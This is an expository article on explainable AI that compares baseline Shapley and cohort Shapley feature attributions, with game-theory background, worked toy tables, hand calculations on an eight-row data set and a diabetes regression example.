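# Baseline Shapley and cohort Shapley, and how the choice of reference changes what a feature's importance means

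## What each method compares a prediction with

Baseline Shapley and cohort Shapley explain a machine-learning model's prediction for a single case, such as a loan applicant. Each method splits the model's output for that case into one number per input feature, such as income or age. This list of numbers is usually called a feature attribution. Both methods calculate it with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Baseline Shapley compares the case with a single reference point, while cohort Shapley compares it with a set of recorded cases, and a feature that ranks first under one method can rank near the bottom under the other.

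Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, separate three senses of "importance". A feature may be important because changing it in the world would change the outcome, because a model built without it would predict less accurately, or because changing it changes the output of the model at hand. A feature can be important in one sense but not the others. Attributions concern the third sense. If a bank's model rejected an applicant because of her postcode, the attribution should give her postcode a large number, even if postcodes have nothing to do with who repays. Below, the *target* is the one case whose prediction needs explaining, and f is the model.

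### Dividing a team's earnings

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as a central solution concept of cooperative game theory. It needs a set of players and a *value function*, a rule v that gives every subset of the players a number, the amount they would earn without the rest. In *Variable importance and explainable AI*, Owen (2022) asks how three people who earn $15 million together should split it. Each would have earned $4 million alone. As pairs, A and B would have earned $9 million, A and C $10 million, and B and C $11 million.

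Suppose the members of a team join one at a time, and each gets credit for the resulting rise in earnings. The credit depends on the order. For example, A adds 4 million when joining first, 5 million when joining after only B, and 6 million when joining after only C. The Shapley value averages each member's credit over every possible order.

| Order of joining | A adds ($m) | B adds ($m) | C adds ($m) |
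|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, put the idea in a sentence: the value measures a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random. As a formula, for player j among d players, it is

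φⱼ = (1/d) × Σ [v(u ∪ {j}) − v(u)] / C(d − 1, |u|)

The sum runs over every subset u that leaves j out, |u| is the number of players in u, and C(d − 1, |u|) counts the subsets of that size. So the formula averages j's contribution over all teams of a given size, and then averages across the sizes. A adds 4 million to an empty team, 5.5 million on average to a team of one and 4 million to a team of two, so its share is the mean of these, 4.5 million. The formula uses only differences between values of v, so adding the same constant to every v(u) doesn't change the shares. The shares add up to v(everyone) minus v(nobody).

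The number of subsets doubles with each extra player, so twenty players form more than a million. When there are many players, the usual remedy is to randomly sample the orders in which they join.

The case for this particular division rests on four axioms, and the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all of them.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same to every team that lacks them both get the same share.
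- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any team gets nothing.
- Additivity: when one adds two value functions together, each player's share in the sum is the sum of that player's two separate shares.

Shapley originally used three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Shapley value* lists as efficiency, symmetry and linearity, with the dummy condition included in efficiency. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, find dummy and symmetry compelling and additivity more debatable, though they use it, as nearly everyone in the field does. Additivity is useful in practice because it makes the attribution for an average of several models the average of their attributions.

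### From players to features

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the Shapley value to individual predictions, with the target's feature values as the players. Older general-purpose methods masked one feature at a time and measured how much the output changed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show how this fails with the expression "1 OR 1". Masking either input leaves the answer at 1, so both inputs get zero importance and the answer goes unexplained. The Shapley value avoids this problem by considering all subsets of the inputs. When both inputs are unknown, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expression has a 3/4 chance of being 1. Knowing that either input is 1 raises that chance to 1. The first input revealed therefore adds 1/4 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 1/8 when averaged over the two orders.

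A business can still earn something when one partner is absent, but a model cannot run with an input missing. If only three of a house-price model's thirteen inputs are known, something has to stand in for the other ten, and the choice of substitute determines the value function. Štrumbelj and Kononenko averaged the model's output over every possible value of the unknown features, with equal weight on each. In earlier work, they had instead retrained the model on every subset of features.

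*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended the Štrumbelj method to bring a range of explanation techniques under one scheme. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which takes v(u) to be the model's expected output given the target's values on u. That expectation depends on the assumed distribution of features, so different assumptions produced different attributions under the same name. Sundararajan and Najmi sorted the variants in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020), which first circulated in 2019. They gave baseline Shapley its name and its own axioms, and noted that earlier work had used versions of it. Masayoshi Mase, Art Owen and Benjamin Seiler invented cohort Shapley, also in 2019, and were finishing their paper when the survey came out.

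### Baseline Shapley

A baseline is a complete set of feature values that serves as the point of comparison. It may be a set of defaults, a particular person, or the average of each feature over the data. Baseline Shapley lets the baseline's values stand in for whatever is missing:

v(u) = f(target's values on u, baseline's values elsewhere)

When u is empty, the model runs on the baseline. Adding a feature to u switches that feature's value from the baseline's to the target's, so the model runs on the target once u contains every feature.

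Owen's slides contain a toy data set that lists a colour and a breakfast for each of five people. The predictions in the last column are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Person | Colour | Breakfast | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | eggs | 3 |
| 2 | red | cereal | 4 |
| 3 | blue | cereal | 6 |
| 4 | red | eggs | 3 |
| 5 (target) | blue | eggs | 9 |

With person 2 as the baseline, the model predicts 4 for red and cereal, 6 if only colour changes to blue, 3 if only breakfast changes to eggs, and 9 if both change. Changing colour adds 2 if it is done first and 6 if it is done second, so colour's share is the average, 4. Changing breakfast subtracts 1 if it is done first and adds 3 if it is done second, so its share is 1. The two shares sum to 5, the difference between the target's prediction and the baseline's.

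Two of those four inputs, blue with cereal and red with eggs, are *hybrid points*, which mix feature values from the target and the baseline. Both match somebody in the table here, but with ten features the method can require up to 1,022 hybrids, and none is guaranteed to resemble a recorded case. Mase and colleagues (2023) list several examples: a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic, a graduate who finished school before being born, and a resident of both Idaho and Los Angeles County. The baseline can be unrealistic too. For example, if it is an average over the data, a yes-or-no feature may have the value 0.4.

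When no single baseline is obvious, one can compute baseline Shapley with many different baselines and average the results. Sundararajan and Najmi call this random baseline Shapley. When every case in the data is used as a baseline once, Mase and colleagues call it *all-baselines Shapley*, the name used here. Because Shapley values are additive, averaging the value functions first and applying the formula once gives the same numbers. In the toy data, persons 1 and 4 as baselines each give colour 6 and breakfast 0. Person 2 gives 4 and 1, person 3 gives 0 and 3, and the target itself gives 0 and 0. The averages over these five baselines are 3.2 for colour and 0.8 for breakfast.

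The method takes all the missing features from the same baseline, whereas some other schemes draw each one independently. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the difference with a model that multiplies two yes-or-no features. The features always agree in the data, with half the cases at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). The prediction for the target (1, 1) is 1, and the average prediction over the recorded cases is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to explain. If the two features are drawn independently, the average drops to 0.25, which leaves 0.75. Averaging over baselines still uses hybrid points and spreads the explanation over more of them.

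### Cohort Shapley

Cohort Shapley works from a list of recorded cases, including the target, and the model's prediction for each, without building any new inputs.

1. For every feature, the user sets a *similarity rule* that decides whether another case counts as like the target on that feature. For a feature with few levels, the rule can be an exact match. For a number it can be a maximum distance, a maximum percentage difference, or membership of the same range, such as ages 25 to 45.
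2. For every subset u of the features, the *cohort* consists of all recorded cases that are like the target on every feature in u. They may or may not be like it on the rest. With d features there are 2^d subsets and so 2^d cohorts, though some may have the same members.
3. The value v(u) is the average prediction over that cohort.
4. The Shapley formula divides the change in this average among the features.

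The cohort for the empty subset of features contains every case. Adding a feature removes the cases that differ from the target on that feature, until only the target's closest matches remain once all the features are included. The cohort always includes the target, so it is never empty. Mase and colleagues call this refinement, and a feature scores highly when refining on it changes the cohort's average prediction a lot.

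In the toy data with exact matching, the average prediction over all five people is 5. Persons 3 and 5 share the target's colour, and their average is 7.5. Persons 1, 4 and 5 ate eggs, as the target did, and their average is 5, so breakfast alone doesn't change the average. Only the target, person 5, meets both conditions, with a prediction of 9. Colour adds 2.5 if it is added first and 4 if it is added second, so its share is the average of the two, 3.25. Breakfast adds 0 if first and 1.5 if second, so its share is 0.75.

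These figures differ slightly from the all-baselines ones because the two methods average over different inputs. Once colour has joined, all-baselines Shapley sets all five people's colour to blue and leaves their breakfasts unchanged, so three of the five inputs have eggs and the average is 7.8. Cohort Shapley keeps only the two people who really are blue, one of whom had eggs, and the average is 7.5. Such gaps can become large when features are strongly related in the data.

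Sundararajan and Najmi describe the same procedure for exact matches, under the name of conditional expectation Shapley on the empirical distribution. Mase and colleagues added the similarity rule, which matters for continuous features, where exact matches are rare. The user must choose how wide to make the rule, and that choice affects the result. Some rules are also asymmetric. With a 10 per cent tolerance around the target's value, a house of 100 square metres is similar to a target of 111, but a house of 111 is not similar to a target of 100. Cohorts for large subsets of features may contain only a handful of cases, and Mase and colleagues concede that their averages can be poorly determined. They still prefer an average of a few real predictions to the model's output at a point that could not exist, which seems fair as long as one reports how small the cohorts became.

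### What there is to divide

The methods can divide different quantities. Baseline Shapley divides f(target) minus f(baseline). All-baselines Shapley divides f(target) minus the average prediction over the data. Cohort Shapley divides the mean of the fully refined cohort minus that same average, which Mase and colleagues call the grand mean. In the toy data, the totals are 5, 4 and 4, respectively.

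The cohort total equals the all-baselines total if nobody else matches the target on every feature, or if those who do have the same average prediction as the target. Exact matching guarantees this when the features include every input the model uses, because identical inputs get identical predictions. A looser rule may also match people whose average prediction differs from the target's. Cohort Shapley then explains the average prediction of the matched group, so the attributions don't add up to the difference between the target's prediction and the grand mean.

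The baseline total equals the other two when the baseline's prediction equals the grand mean. For a linear model, this is always true if the baseline is the average of every feature. For other models it is a coincidence, so comparing the sizes of two attributions without checking the totals can mislead. Even when the totals are equal, the methods can divide them differently, as with the 3.2 and 3.25 for colour.

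### Changing a value and learning a value

Suppose a courier charges only by weight. Repacking a parcel in a larger box without changing its weight doesn't change the fee. But if all we know about a parcel is that its box is large, our estimate of the fee should go up, because large boxes tend to be heavy.

Baseline Shapley changes only the parcel's size, reruns the tariff and finds the same fee, so size gets zero. Cohort Shapley narrows the set of past parcels to the large ones and finds that their average fee is higher, so size gets a positive share. Both results are correct, because baseline Shapley describes the tariff alone, while cohort Shapley also reflects which parcels people send.

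Mase and colleagues adopt terms from Kumar and colleagues (2020). Methods that change feature values and rerun the model are *interventional*, and methods that change what is known about the target are *conditional*. Kumar and colleagues saw a dilemma in choosing between them. An interventional method may require the model to price a parcel the size of a wardrobe with the weight of a letter. A conditional method avoids such parcels but depends on a joint distribution of the features, which describes how sizes and weights occur together. Cohort Shapley takes that distribution from the recorded cases, coarsened by the similarity rule, and its inventors accept that this does not resolve the dilemma.

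When two features carry nearly the same information and the model uses only one, Owen notes that baseline Shapley credits the one used, while cohort Shapley shares the credit between them because cases similar on one feature are also similar on the other. Cohort Shapley can therefore reveal that a model uses a proxy for a protected characteristic, though Owen adds that it can also produce false positives.

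The two families are formally closer than their terminology implies. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that, for any target and any baseline, there is a distribution of features under which the conditional calculation comes arbitrarily close to baseline Shapley. Both families use the same formula and differ in which population of cases, real or constructed, they average over.

### What the axioms leave open

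Authors often justify a Shapley attribution by citing the uniqueness theorem, which shows that only one attribution satisfies four reasonable axioms. The theorem applies only once someone has supplied the value function, v. Owen writes "Given the value function, Shapley does the rest" in slides that list the value functions of the rival methods one under another.

Sundararajan and Najmi attribute the problem to there being two functions, the model f and the value function v. The axioms constrain how v is divided, but readers tend to take them as guarantees about f. In the courier example, box size is a dummy for the tariff, since changing it never alters the fee. It is also a dummy for baseline Shapley's value function, but not for cohort Shapley's, because the average fee changes when the cohort narrows to large boxes. Cohort Shapley therefore satisfies the dummy axiom and still gives credit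 to an *unused feature*, one on which the model's output does not depend. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a defect, since an auditor who sees the number may wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to the feature. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that the practice is controversial but consider it an advantage in work on fairness, where a characteristic that the model never received may still affect its predictions through associated features.

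An experiment cannot easily show which definition of importance is right. Anyone can compute f at any input, so there is no hidden true attribution for the methods to estimate. Mase and colleagues conclude that a contest like those that rank prediction methods would not settle the question.

Sundararajan and Najmi instead state the axioms about f directly. They keep dummy, symmetry and linearity and add two conditions. First, changing a feature's units, for instance from Celsius to Fahrenheit, should not affect its attribution. Second, if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, a higher value of that feature in the target should never lower its attribution. Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies all of these axioms and some technical conditions. This result is stronger than an appeal to Shapley's theorem alone, but it assumes the baseline has already been chosen. Two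 analysts who choose different baselines for the same applicant can reach different attributions that both satisfy every axiom.

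## Eight rows of data worked by hand: when the two methods agree and when they part

Mase and colleagues illustrate cohort Shapley with a table small enough to check by hand. It has three features, each either 0 or 1, and its eight rows contain every combination once. The target is row 1, where all three features are 0.

| Row | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | f₁ = x₁ − 2x₂ | f₂ = x₁x₂(1 − x₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
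| 1 (target) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The model f₁ is linear and ignores x₃. The model f₂ outputs 1 on row 7 and 0 everywhere else. Mase and colleagues work through the table first with row 7 and then without it, as if its combination of values were impossible. Removing row 7 removes only the combination of all three values, since any two of them also occur together in some other row.

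Mase and colleagues calculate only the cohort values. The baseline values below come from applying the definition of baseline Shapley to the same rows.

### With all eight rows

For f₁, the average prediction is −1/2 and the target's prediction is 0, so the difference to explain is 1/2. The baseline is the mean of each feature, which is 1/2 for all three. The model's output at the baseline is 1/2 − 2 × 1/2 = −1/2, the same as the average prediction, so both methods divide the same total among the features.

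The table lists every subset of features with its cohort and its hybrid point.

| Subset | Cohort | Mean f₁ over cohort | Hybrid point | f₁ at hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 8 | −1/2 | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | −1/2 |
| x₁ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1 | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | −1 |
| x₂ | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1/2 | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 1/2 |
| x₃ | 1, 3, 5, 7 | −1/2 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | −1/2 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1, 2 | 0 | (0, 0, 1/2) | 0 |
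| x₁, x₃ | 1, 3 | −1 | (0, 1/2, 0) | −1 |
| x₂, x₃ | 1, 5 | 1/2 | (1/2, 0, 0) | 1/2 |
| all | 1 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The two columns of values are identical, so the Shapley formula must return the same shares for both. Three features can join in six orders. In two of them x₁ joins first, in two it joins last, in one it follows x₂ alone, and in one it follows x₃ alone. Its share is therefore

(1/6) × [2(−1 + 1/2) + 2(0 − 1/2) + (0 − 1/2) + (−1 + 1/2)] = −1/2

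Adding x₁ always lowers the value by 1/2, adding x₂ always raises it by 1, and adding x₃ never changes it. Both methods give these features Shapley values of −1/2, 1 and 0 respectively, which sum to 1/2.

The share of x₁ is negative, although its coefficient in f₁ is positive, because the target has the low value of x₁ and so does not get the 1 that f₁ adds for half the rows. The target also does not get the deduction of 2 for x₂ = 1, which is worth 1 on average. Seven of the eight hybrid points contain a 1/2 and match no row, but this causes no problem for this model.

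### Without row 7

Deleting row 7 lowers the means of x₁ and x₂ to 3/7 and raises the mean of x₃ to 4/7. The average of f₁ over the remaining rows is −3/7, and its output at the new means is also 3/7 − 6/7 = −3/7, so both methods now divide a total of 3/7 among the features.

| Subset | Cohort | Mean f₁ over cohort | f₁ at hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 6, 8 | −3/7 | −3/7 |
| x₁ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1 | −6/7 |
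| x₂ | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| x₃ | 1, 3, 5 | −1/3 | −3/7 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁, x₃ | 1, 3 | −1 | −6/7 |
| x₂, x₃ | 1, 5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| all | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The cohort shares, with the terms in the same order as before (joining first, joining last, then following each of the other features alone), are

- x₁: (1/6) × [2(−1 + 3/7) + 2(0 − 1/2) + (0 − 1/2) + (−1 + 1/3)] = −139/252
- x₂: (1/6) × [2(1/2 + 3/7) + 2(0 + 1) + (0 + 1) + (1/2 + 1/3)] = 239/252
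- x₃: (1/6) × [2(−1/3 + 3/7) + 0 + 0 + 0] = 8/252

For baseline Shapley, switching x₁ from 3/7 to 0 lowers f₁ by 3/7, whatever order the features are switched in. Switching x₂ from 3/7 to 0 raises f₁ by 6/7, and switching x₃ does nothing.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | −0.552 | 0.948 | 0.032 | 0.429 |
| Baseline Shapley, mean baseline | −0.429 | 0.857 | 0 | 0.429 |

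The formula for f₁ still does not use x₃, yet cohort Shapley now gives x₃ a share. With all eight rows, the predictions averaged −1/2 whether x₃ was 0 or 1. Row 7 had x₃ = 0 and a prediction of −1, so deleting it raises the average for x₃ = 0 to −1/3 and leaves the average for x₃ = 1 at −1/2. Learning that the target has x₃ = 0 therefore raises the expected prediction from −3/7, the average over the seven remaining rows, to −1/3.

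That rise, from −3/7 to −1/3, is 2/21 and combines two effects. Among the rows with x₃ = 0, the chance that x₁ = 1 falls from 3/7 to 1/3, and so does the chance that x₂ = 1. The fall for x₁ lowers the expected prediction by 2/21, and the fall for x₂, with its coefficient of −2, raises it by 4/21. In a model x₁ − x₂, the two effects would cancel and x₃ would get no credit.

Only the orders in which x₃ joins first contribute to its share. Row 7 had x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, so cohorts that match the target on x₁ or x₂ already excluded it, and deleting it doesn't change them. Two of the six orders start with x₃, so x₃ gets a third of 2/21, or 8/252.

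*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that, for linear models in general, averaging over baselines always assigns zero importance to a feature whose coefficient is zero. A conditional method is guaranteed to do so only if the feature is independent of the others.

The share of x₃ is small here because one missing row creates only a weak relationship. If only rows 1, 4, 5 and 8 remain, x₂ always equals x₃, so narrowing the cohort on x₃ removes the same rows as narrowing it on x₂. Cohort Shapley then gives −1/2 to x₁ and 1/2 each to x₂ and x₃, while baseline Shapley at the means still gives −1/2, 1 and 0. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, report the same pattern for a linear model with normally distributed data. The model's third feature has a coefficient of zero but correlates strongly with the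 second, and the conditional method gives both features equally high values.

### A model that is zero on every recorded row

On the seven remaining rows, f₂ always outputs 0. Every cohort therefore averages 0, and cohort Shapley gives each feature 0.

Baseline Shapley with row 8 as the baseline also has a total of 0 to divide, since the model outputs 0 on both row 8 and the target. But the method has to run f₂ on every combination of values from (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and changing x₃ alone produces (1, 1, 0), the deleted row, where the output is 1. In the two orders that start with x₃, the output rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 when the next feature changes. So x₃ gets 1 in two of the six orders, and x₁ and x₂ each get −1 in one. The shares are −1/6, −1/6 and 1/3, and they are nonzero only because of the model's output on (1, 1, 0), an input that cannot occur.

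Averaging over baselines weakens the effect but does not remove it. The target is all zeros, so mixing it with a baseline can only turn ones into zeros. Only a baseline with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 can therefore produce (1, 1, 0), and row 8 is the only remaining row with both. The other six baselines give 0 to every feature, so the average is row 8's shares divided by seven: −1/42, −1/42 and 1/21.

The mean baseline also changes the total of the baseline Shapley values. At (3/7, 3/7, 4/7), the output of f₂ is 3/7 × 3/7 × 3/7, or about 0.079, although no recorded row has a prediction above 0. The values therefore sum to the target's prediction minus about 0.079, which is negative.

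| Reference for f₂, seven rows | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 8 as baseline | −0.167 | −0.167 | 0.333 | 0 |
| All seven rows as baselines | −0.024 | −0.024 | 0.048 | 0 |
| Feature means as baseline | −0.057 | −0.057 | 0.035 | −0.079 |

A model that outputs 0 everywhere would make the same predictions as f₂ for every case that can exist. Cohort Shapley uses only those predictions, so it gives both models the same feature importances, while baseline Shapley can give them different ones. An engineer checking the code might want to know that f₂ contains a rule for (1, 1, 0), but the rule is irrelevant to someone who wants to know why a real case received its prediction.

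The difference also matters when a model's owner wants to hide unfair predictions. Mase and colleagues cite 2020 work by Slack and others, in which an algorithm made unfair predictions on real cases but passed as fair because of its predictions at synthetic points. The attack worked on SHAP and LIME, another popular method, both of which run the model on mixed inputs. Cohort Shapley never evaluates the model at those points, so predictions planted there cannot affect it. Mixed inputs also arise with real data, as with the Boston house prices below.

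### When the methods must agree

With row 7 back in the table, cohort Shapley gives −1/12, −1/12 and 1/24 for f₂. Two baselines now contribute to all-baselines Shapley. Row 8 gives −1/6, −1/6 and 1/3 as before, row 7 gives −1/2, −1/2 and 0, and the other six give zeros. Averaging over all eight baselines gives the same values as cohort Shapley, −1/12, −1/12 and 1/24.

Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two methods must agree whenever the features are independent. For any subset u of the features, all-baselines Shapley overwrites the features in u with the target's values in every row and averages the model's outputs. Cohort Shapley with exact matching averages the outputs only for rows that already had the target's values on u. Both methods give the model the target's values on u, so their averages can differ only if the remaining features have a different mix of values in the matching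 rows than in the whole table. Independence rules out such a difference, so the averages are equal for every subset, and the shares are therefore equal too.

The subset containing only x₃ shows how the proof fails without row 7. In the full table, x₁ and x₂ are both 1 in a quarter of all rows and in a quarter of the rows with x₃ = 0. After the deletion, they are both 1 in one of the seven remaining rows but in none of the three with x₃ = 0, so the all-baselines value of f₂ for this subset is 1/7 and the cohort value is 0.

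The features must be exactly independent in the recorded rows. Deleting any one of the eight rows would break this independence. If x₁ = 1 in k of the remaining seven rows and x₂ = 1 in m of them, independence requires km/7 rows to have both. Seven is prime, so km/7 is never a whole number when k and m are between 1 and 6. In a large data set, features that are unrelated in the population are close to independent in the recorded rows, and the two methods should nearly agree as long as the cohorts are large.

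Continuous features are an exception. If no two people share an exact value, matching the target on any single feature leaves only the target in the cohort, even if the features are independent in the population. A looser similarity rule enlarges the cohorts, but their values are then only near the target's, so the proof no longer applies exactly.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that interventional and conditional value functions agree only when the features are mutually independent, and that otherwise their Shapley values differ. This is too strong, because independence is necessary only for the methods to agree on every model and every target. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example from the previous section, the model multiplies two yes-or-no features, with half the cases at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). For the target (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives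 each feature 1/2 and the baseline (1, 1) gives each 0, so the all-baselines shares are 1/4 each. For the cohort shares, learning either feature raises the average from 1/2 to 1 and learning the other adds nothing, which again gives 1/4 each. The two features always have the same value, yet the shares agree because both methods split a total of 1/2 between two features with identical roles.

For a linear model, the mean baseline and all-baselines Shapley always agree, even when the features are related. Switching feature j from the baseline's value to the target's changes the output by the coefficient βⱼ times the difference between the two values, whatever values the other features have, so the feature's share is the same in every order. Averaging these shares over many baselines replaces the baseline's value with the feature's mean. For f₁ on the seven rows, the shares are −1, 2 and 0 with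 row 8 as the baseline; 0, 2 and 0 with row 3 or 4; −1, 0 and 0 with row 5 or 6; and all zero with row 1 or 2. The averages are −3/7, 6/7 and 0, the same as with the mean baseline.

Chen and colleagues give another reason to use the mean with a linear model. They compare two versions of a model that make the same prediction for the same man, but one codes male as 0 and the other as 1. With a baseline of all zeros, his gender gets a value of 0 in the first version and −10 in the second. With the mean baseline, it gets the same value in both, because recoding reverses the sign of both the coefficient and the man's distance from the mean.

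All three methods agree when the model is linear and the features are independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) prove in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that feature j's conditional share is then βⱼ(tⱼ − mean of xⱼ), where tⱼ is the target's value. The mean baseline has the same formula, which is why f₁ gave identical columns on the eight rows.

| Model | Independent features | Related features |
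|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three agree | Mean baseline and all-baselines agree |
| Not linear | Cohort and all-baselines agree | No agreement guaranteed |

Even when features are independent, baseline Shapley with the mean as its baseline can disagree with all-baselines and cohort Shapley, as a model with one feature shows. Let f = x², with two recorded cases at x = −1 and x = 1, and let the target be the case at x = 1. The mean of x is 0 and the model outputs 0 there, so baseline Shapley gives the feature an attribution of 1. The mean is a poor stand-in for a typical case here, because both recorded predictions are 1. The target's prediction therefore equals the average prediction, and all-baselines and cohort Shapley both give the feature an attribution of 0.

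These conditions guarantee agreement, but the methods can also agree without them. With all eight rows, the mean baseline gives f₂ attributions of −1/12, −1/12 and 1/24, the same as the other two methods. Although f₂ is not linear, it is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed. When the features are independent, the average of a product like f₂ equals the product of the averages, so using the means gives the same result.

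Even when the two methods agree, their answer depends on which rows are in the data. Mase and colleagues give the chance of catching measles as 0.90 for an exposed person without immunity, 0.03 for an exposed person with immunity, and 0 for anyone not exposed. The 0.03 comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the other figures are hypothetical. For a target who is exposed and not immune, exposure gets nearly all of the 0.90 if nearly everyone in the data is unexposed and not immune. If nearly everyone is instead exposed and immune, the lack of immunity gets nearly all of the 0.87 difference between 0.90 and 0.03. This happens even if exposure and immunity are independent.

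### Forcing independence

Drawing each feature separately from its own column restores agreement between the two methods, but it breaks every relationship between features, so the results describe a different population. In the example of two features that always match, each feature's share rises from 1/4 to 3/8.

With f₂ and the seven rows, drawing each feature separately produces the supposedly impossible row (1, 1, 0) with probability 3/7 × 3/7 × 3/7, or about 8 per cent. The target's prediction of 0 therefore looks below average, although every recorded prediction is 0.

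All-baselines Shapley ignores relationships between the features taken from the target and those taken from the baseline. Chen and colleagues describe this independence assumption as the milder one because it keeps the relationships within each group. Impossible combinations can therefore arise only from mixing the two groups. Drawing each missing feature separately can also produce impossible combinations among the missing features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) treats drawing features separately as a distinct variant of the Shapley value and concludes that it makes the problem of unrealistic inputs worse.

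### The population behind a single baseline

A conditional calculation can come arbitrarily close to baseline Shapley under a suitable distribution of features. An earlier result by Lundberg and Lee covered only linear models with independent features and the mean as baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi's proof works for any model and any baseline, and it constructs the distribution explicitly.

In the invented population, each feature independently has the target's value with a small probability ε and the baseline's value otherwise, so nearly every case is a copy of the baseline. Among the cases that match the target on some subset u of the features, each remaining feature still has the baseline's value with probability 1 − ε, so almost all of these cases are the hybrid point with the target's values on u and the baseline's elsewhere. As ε shrinks to zero, the average prediction over the matching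 cases approaches the model's output at that hybrid point, which is the value that baseline Shapley uses.

For f₂ with row 8 as the baseline, each feature is 0 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. The average prediction is ε(1 − ε)² over everyone and (1 − ε)² among the cases with x₃ = 0. It is 0 for every other subset. The Shapley formula then gives:

| ε | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.162 | −0.162 | 0.243 |
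| 0.01 | −0.167 | −0.167 | 0.323 |
| 0.001 | −0.167 | −0.167 | 0.332 |
| Baseline Shapley | −0.167 | −0.167 | 0.333 |

At ε = 0.01, the combination (1, 1, 0) makes up about 1 per cent of the invented population but 98 per cent of its cases with x₃ = 0. It does not appear in the seven recorded rows. Restricting to cases with x₃ = 0 therefore raises the average prediction almost to 1 in the invented population but leaves it at 0 in the recorded rows, although the conditional calculation is the same in both.

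The construction depends on both the target and the baseline, so explaining a different row would require a different invented population. Cohort Shapley takes its averages from the same recorded rows for every target and changes only which rows count as similar.

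## A diabetes model that ignores seven of its ten inputs

Sundararajan and Najmi tried both methods on a model that anyone can understand from its coefficients. Their data, from the scikit-learn software library, give ten features for each of 442 people with diabetes: age, sex, body mass index (BMI), average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements, s1 to s6. The model predicts a score for how far the disease has progressed a year later.

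They fitted the model by Lasso regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. Three features kept nonzero coefficients: BMI (399), s5 (291) and blood pressure (4.9). The library scales every feature to a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a rise of one standard deviation adds about 19 points to the prediction for BMI, 14 for s5 and only 0.2 for blood pressure. The average score is about 154. The other seven features, including age and sex, have no effect on the prediction. The model explains only 35 per cent of the variance in the scores, but this matters little here because an attribution concerns the model's output, regardless of how well the model fits.

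Sundararajan and Najmi then explained the predictions for 20 patients. Baseline Shapley gave the seven unused features zero, as it always does for features a model doesn't use, but cohort Shapley with exact matching gave them nonzero shares.

### A feature and its copy

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how an unused feature gets credit. Its example has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are both 0 in half the cases and both 1 in the other half. The model, f = x₁, ignores x₂. For the target (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to divide between the two features.

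This model makes the same predictions on the same cases as the model that multiplied two matching features, so cohort Shapley again gives each feature 1/4. All-baselines Shapley also gave each feature 1/4 for the product, but here it gives x₁ the full 1/2 and x₂ nothing, because replacing x₂ never changes the output.

Many other models make the same predictions on these cases. A model could use x₂ instead of x₁, average the two, or combine them in a more unusual way.

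| Model | All-baselines: x₁ | All-baselines: x₂ | Cohort: x₁ | Cohort: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10x₁ − 9x₂ | 5 | −4.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Baseline Shapley gives importance to whichever copy the model uses, while the cohort values are the same either way. This matters in practice with lasso, whose penalty tends to keep one of two closely related features and drop the other, and small details of the sample can determine which. Mase and colleagues count this against baseline Shapley, since the choice of model or even the random seed used in fitting can determine which of two near-identical features looks important. But that instability comes from the fitting, and the baseline values correctly reflect it. A zero for s2 means only that this particular diabetes model does not use s2, and should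 not be read as a finding about diabetes.

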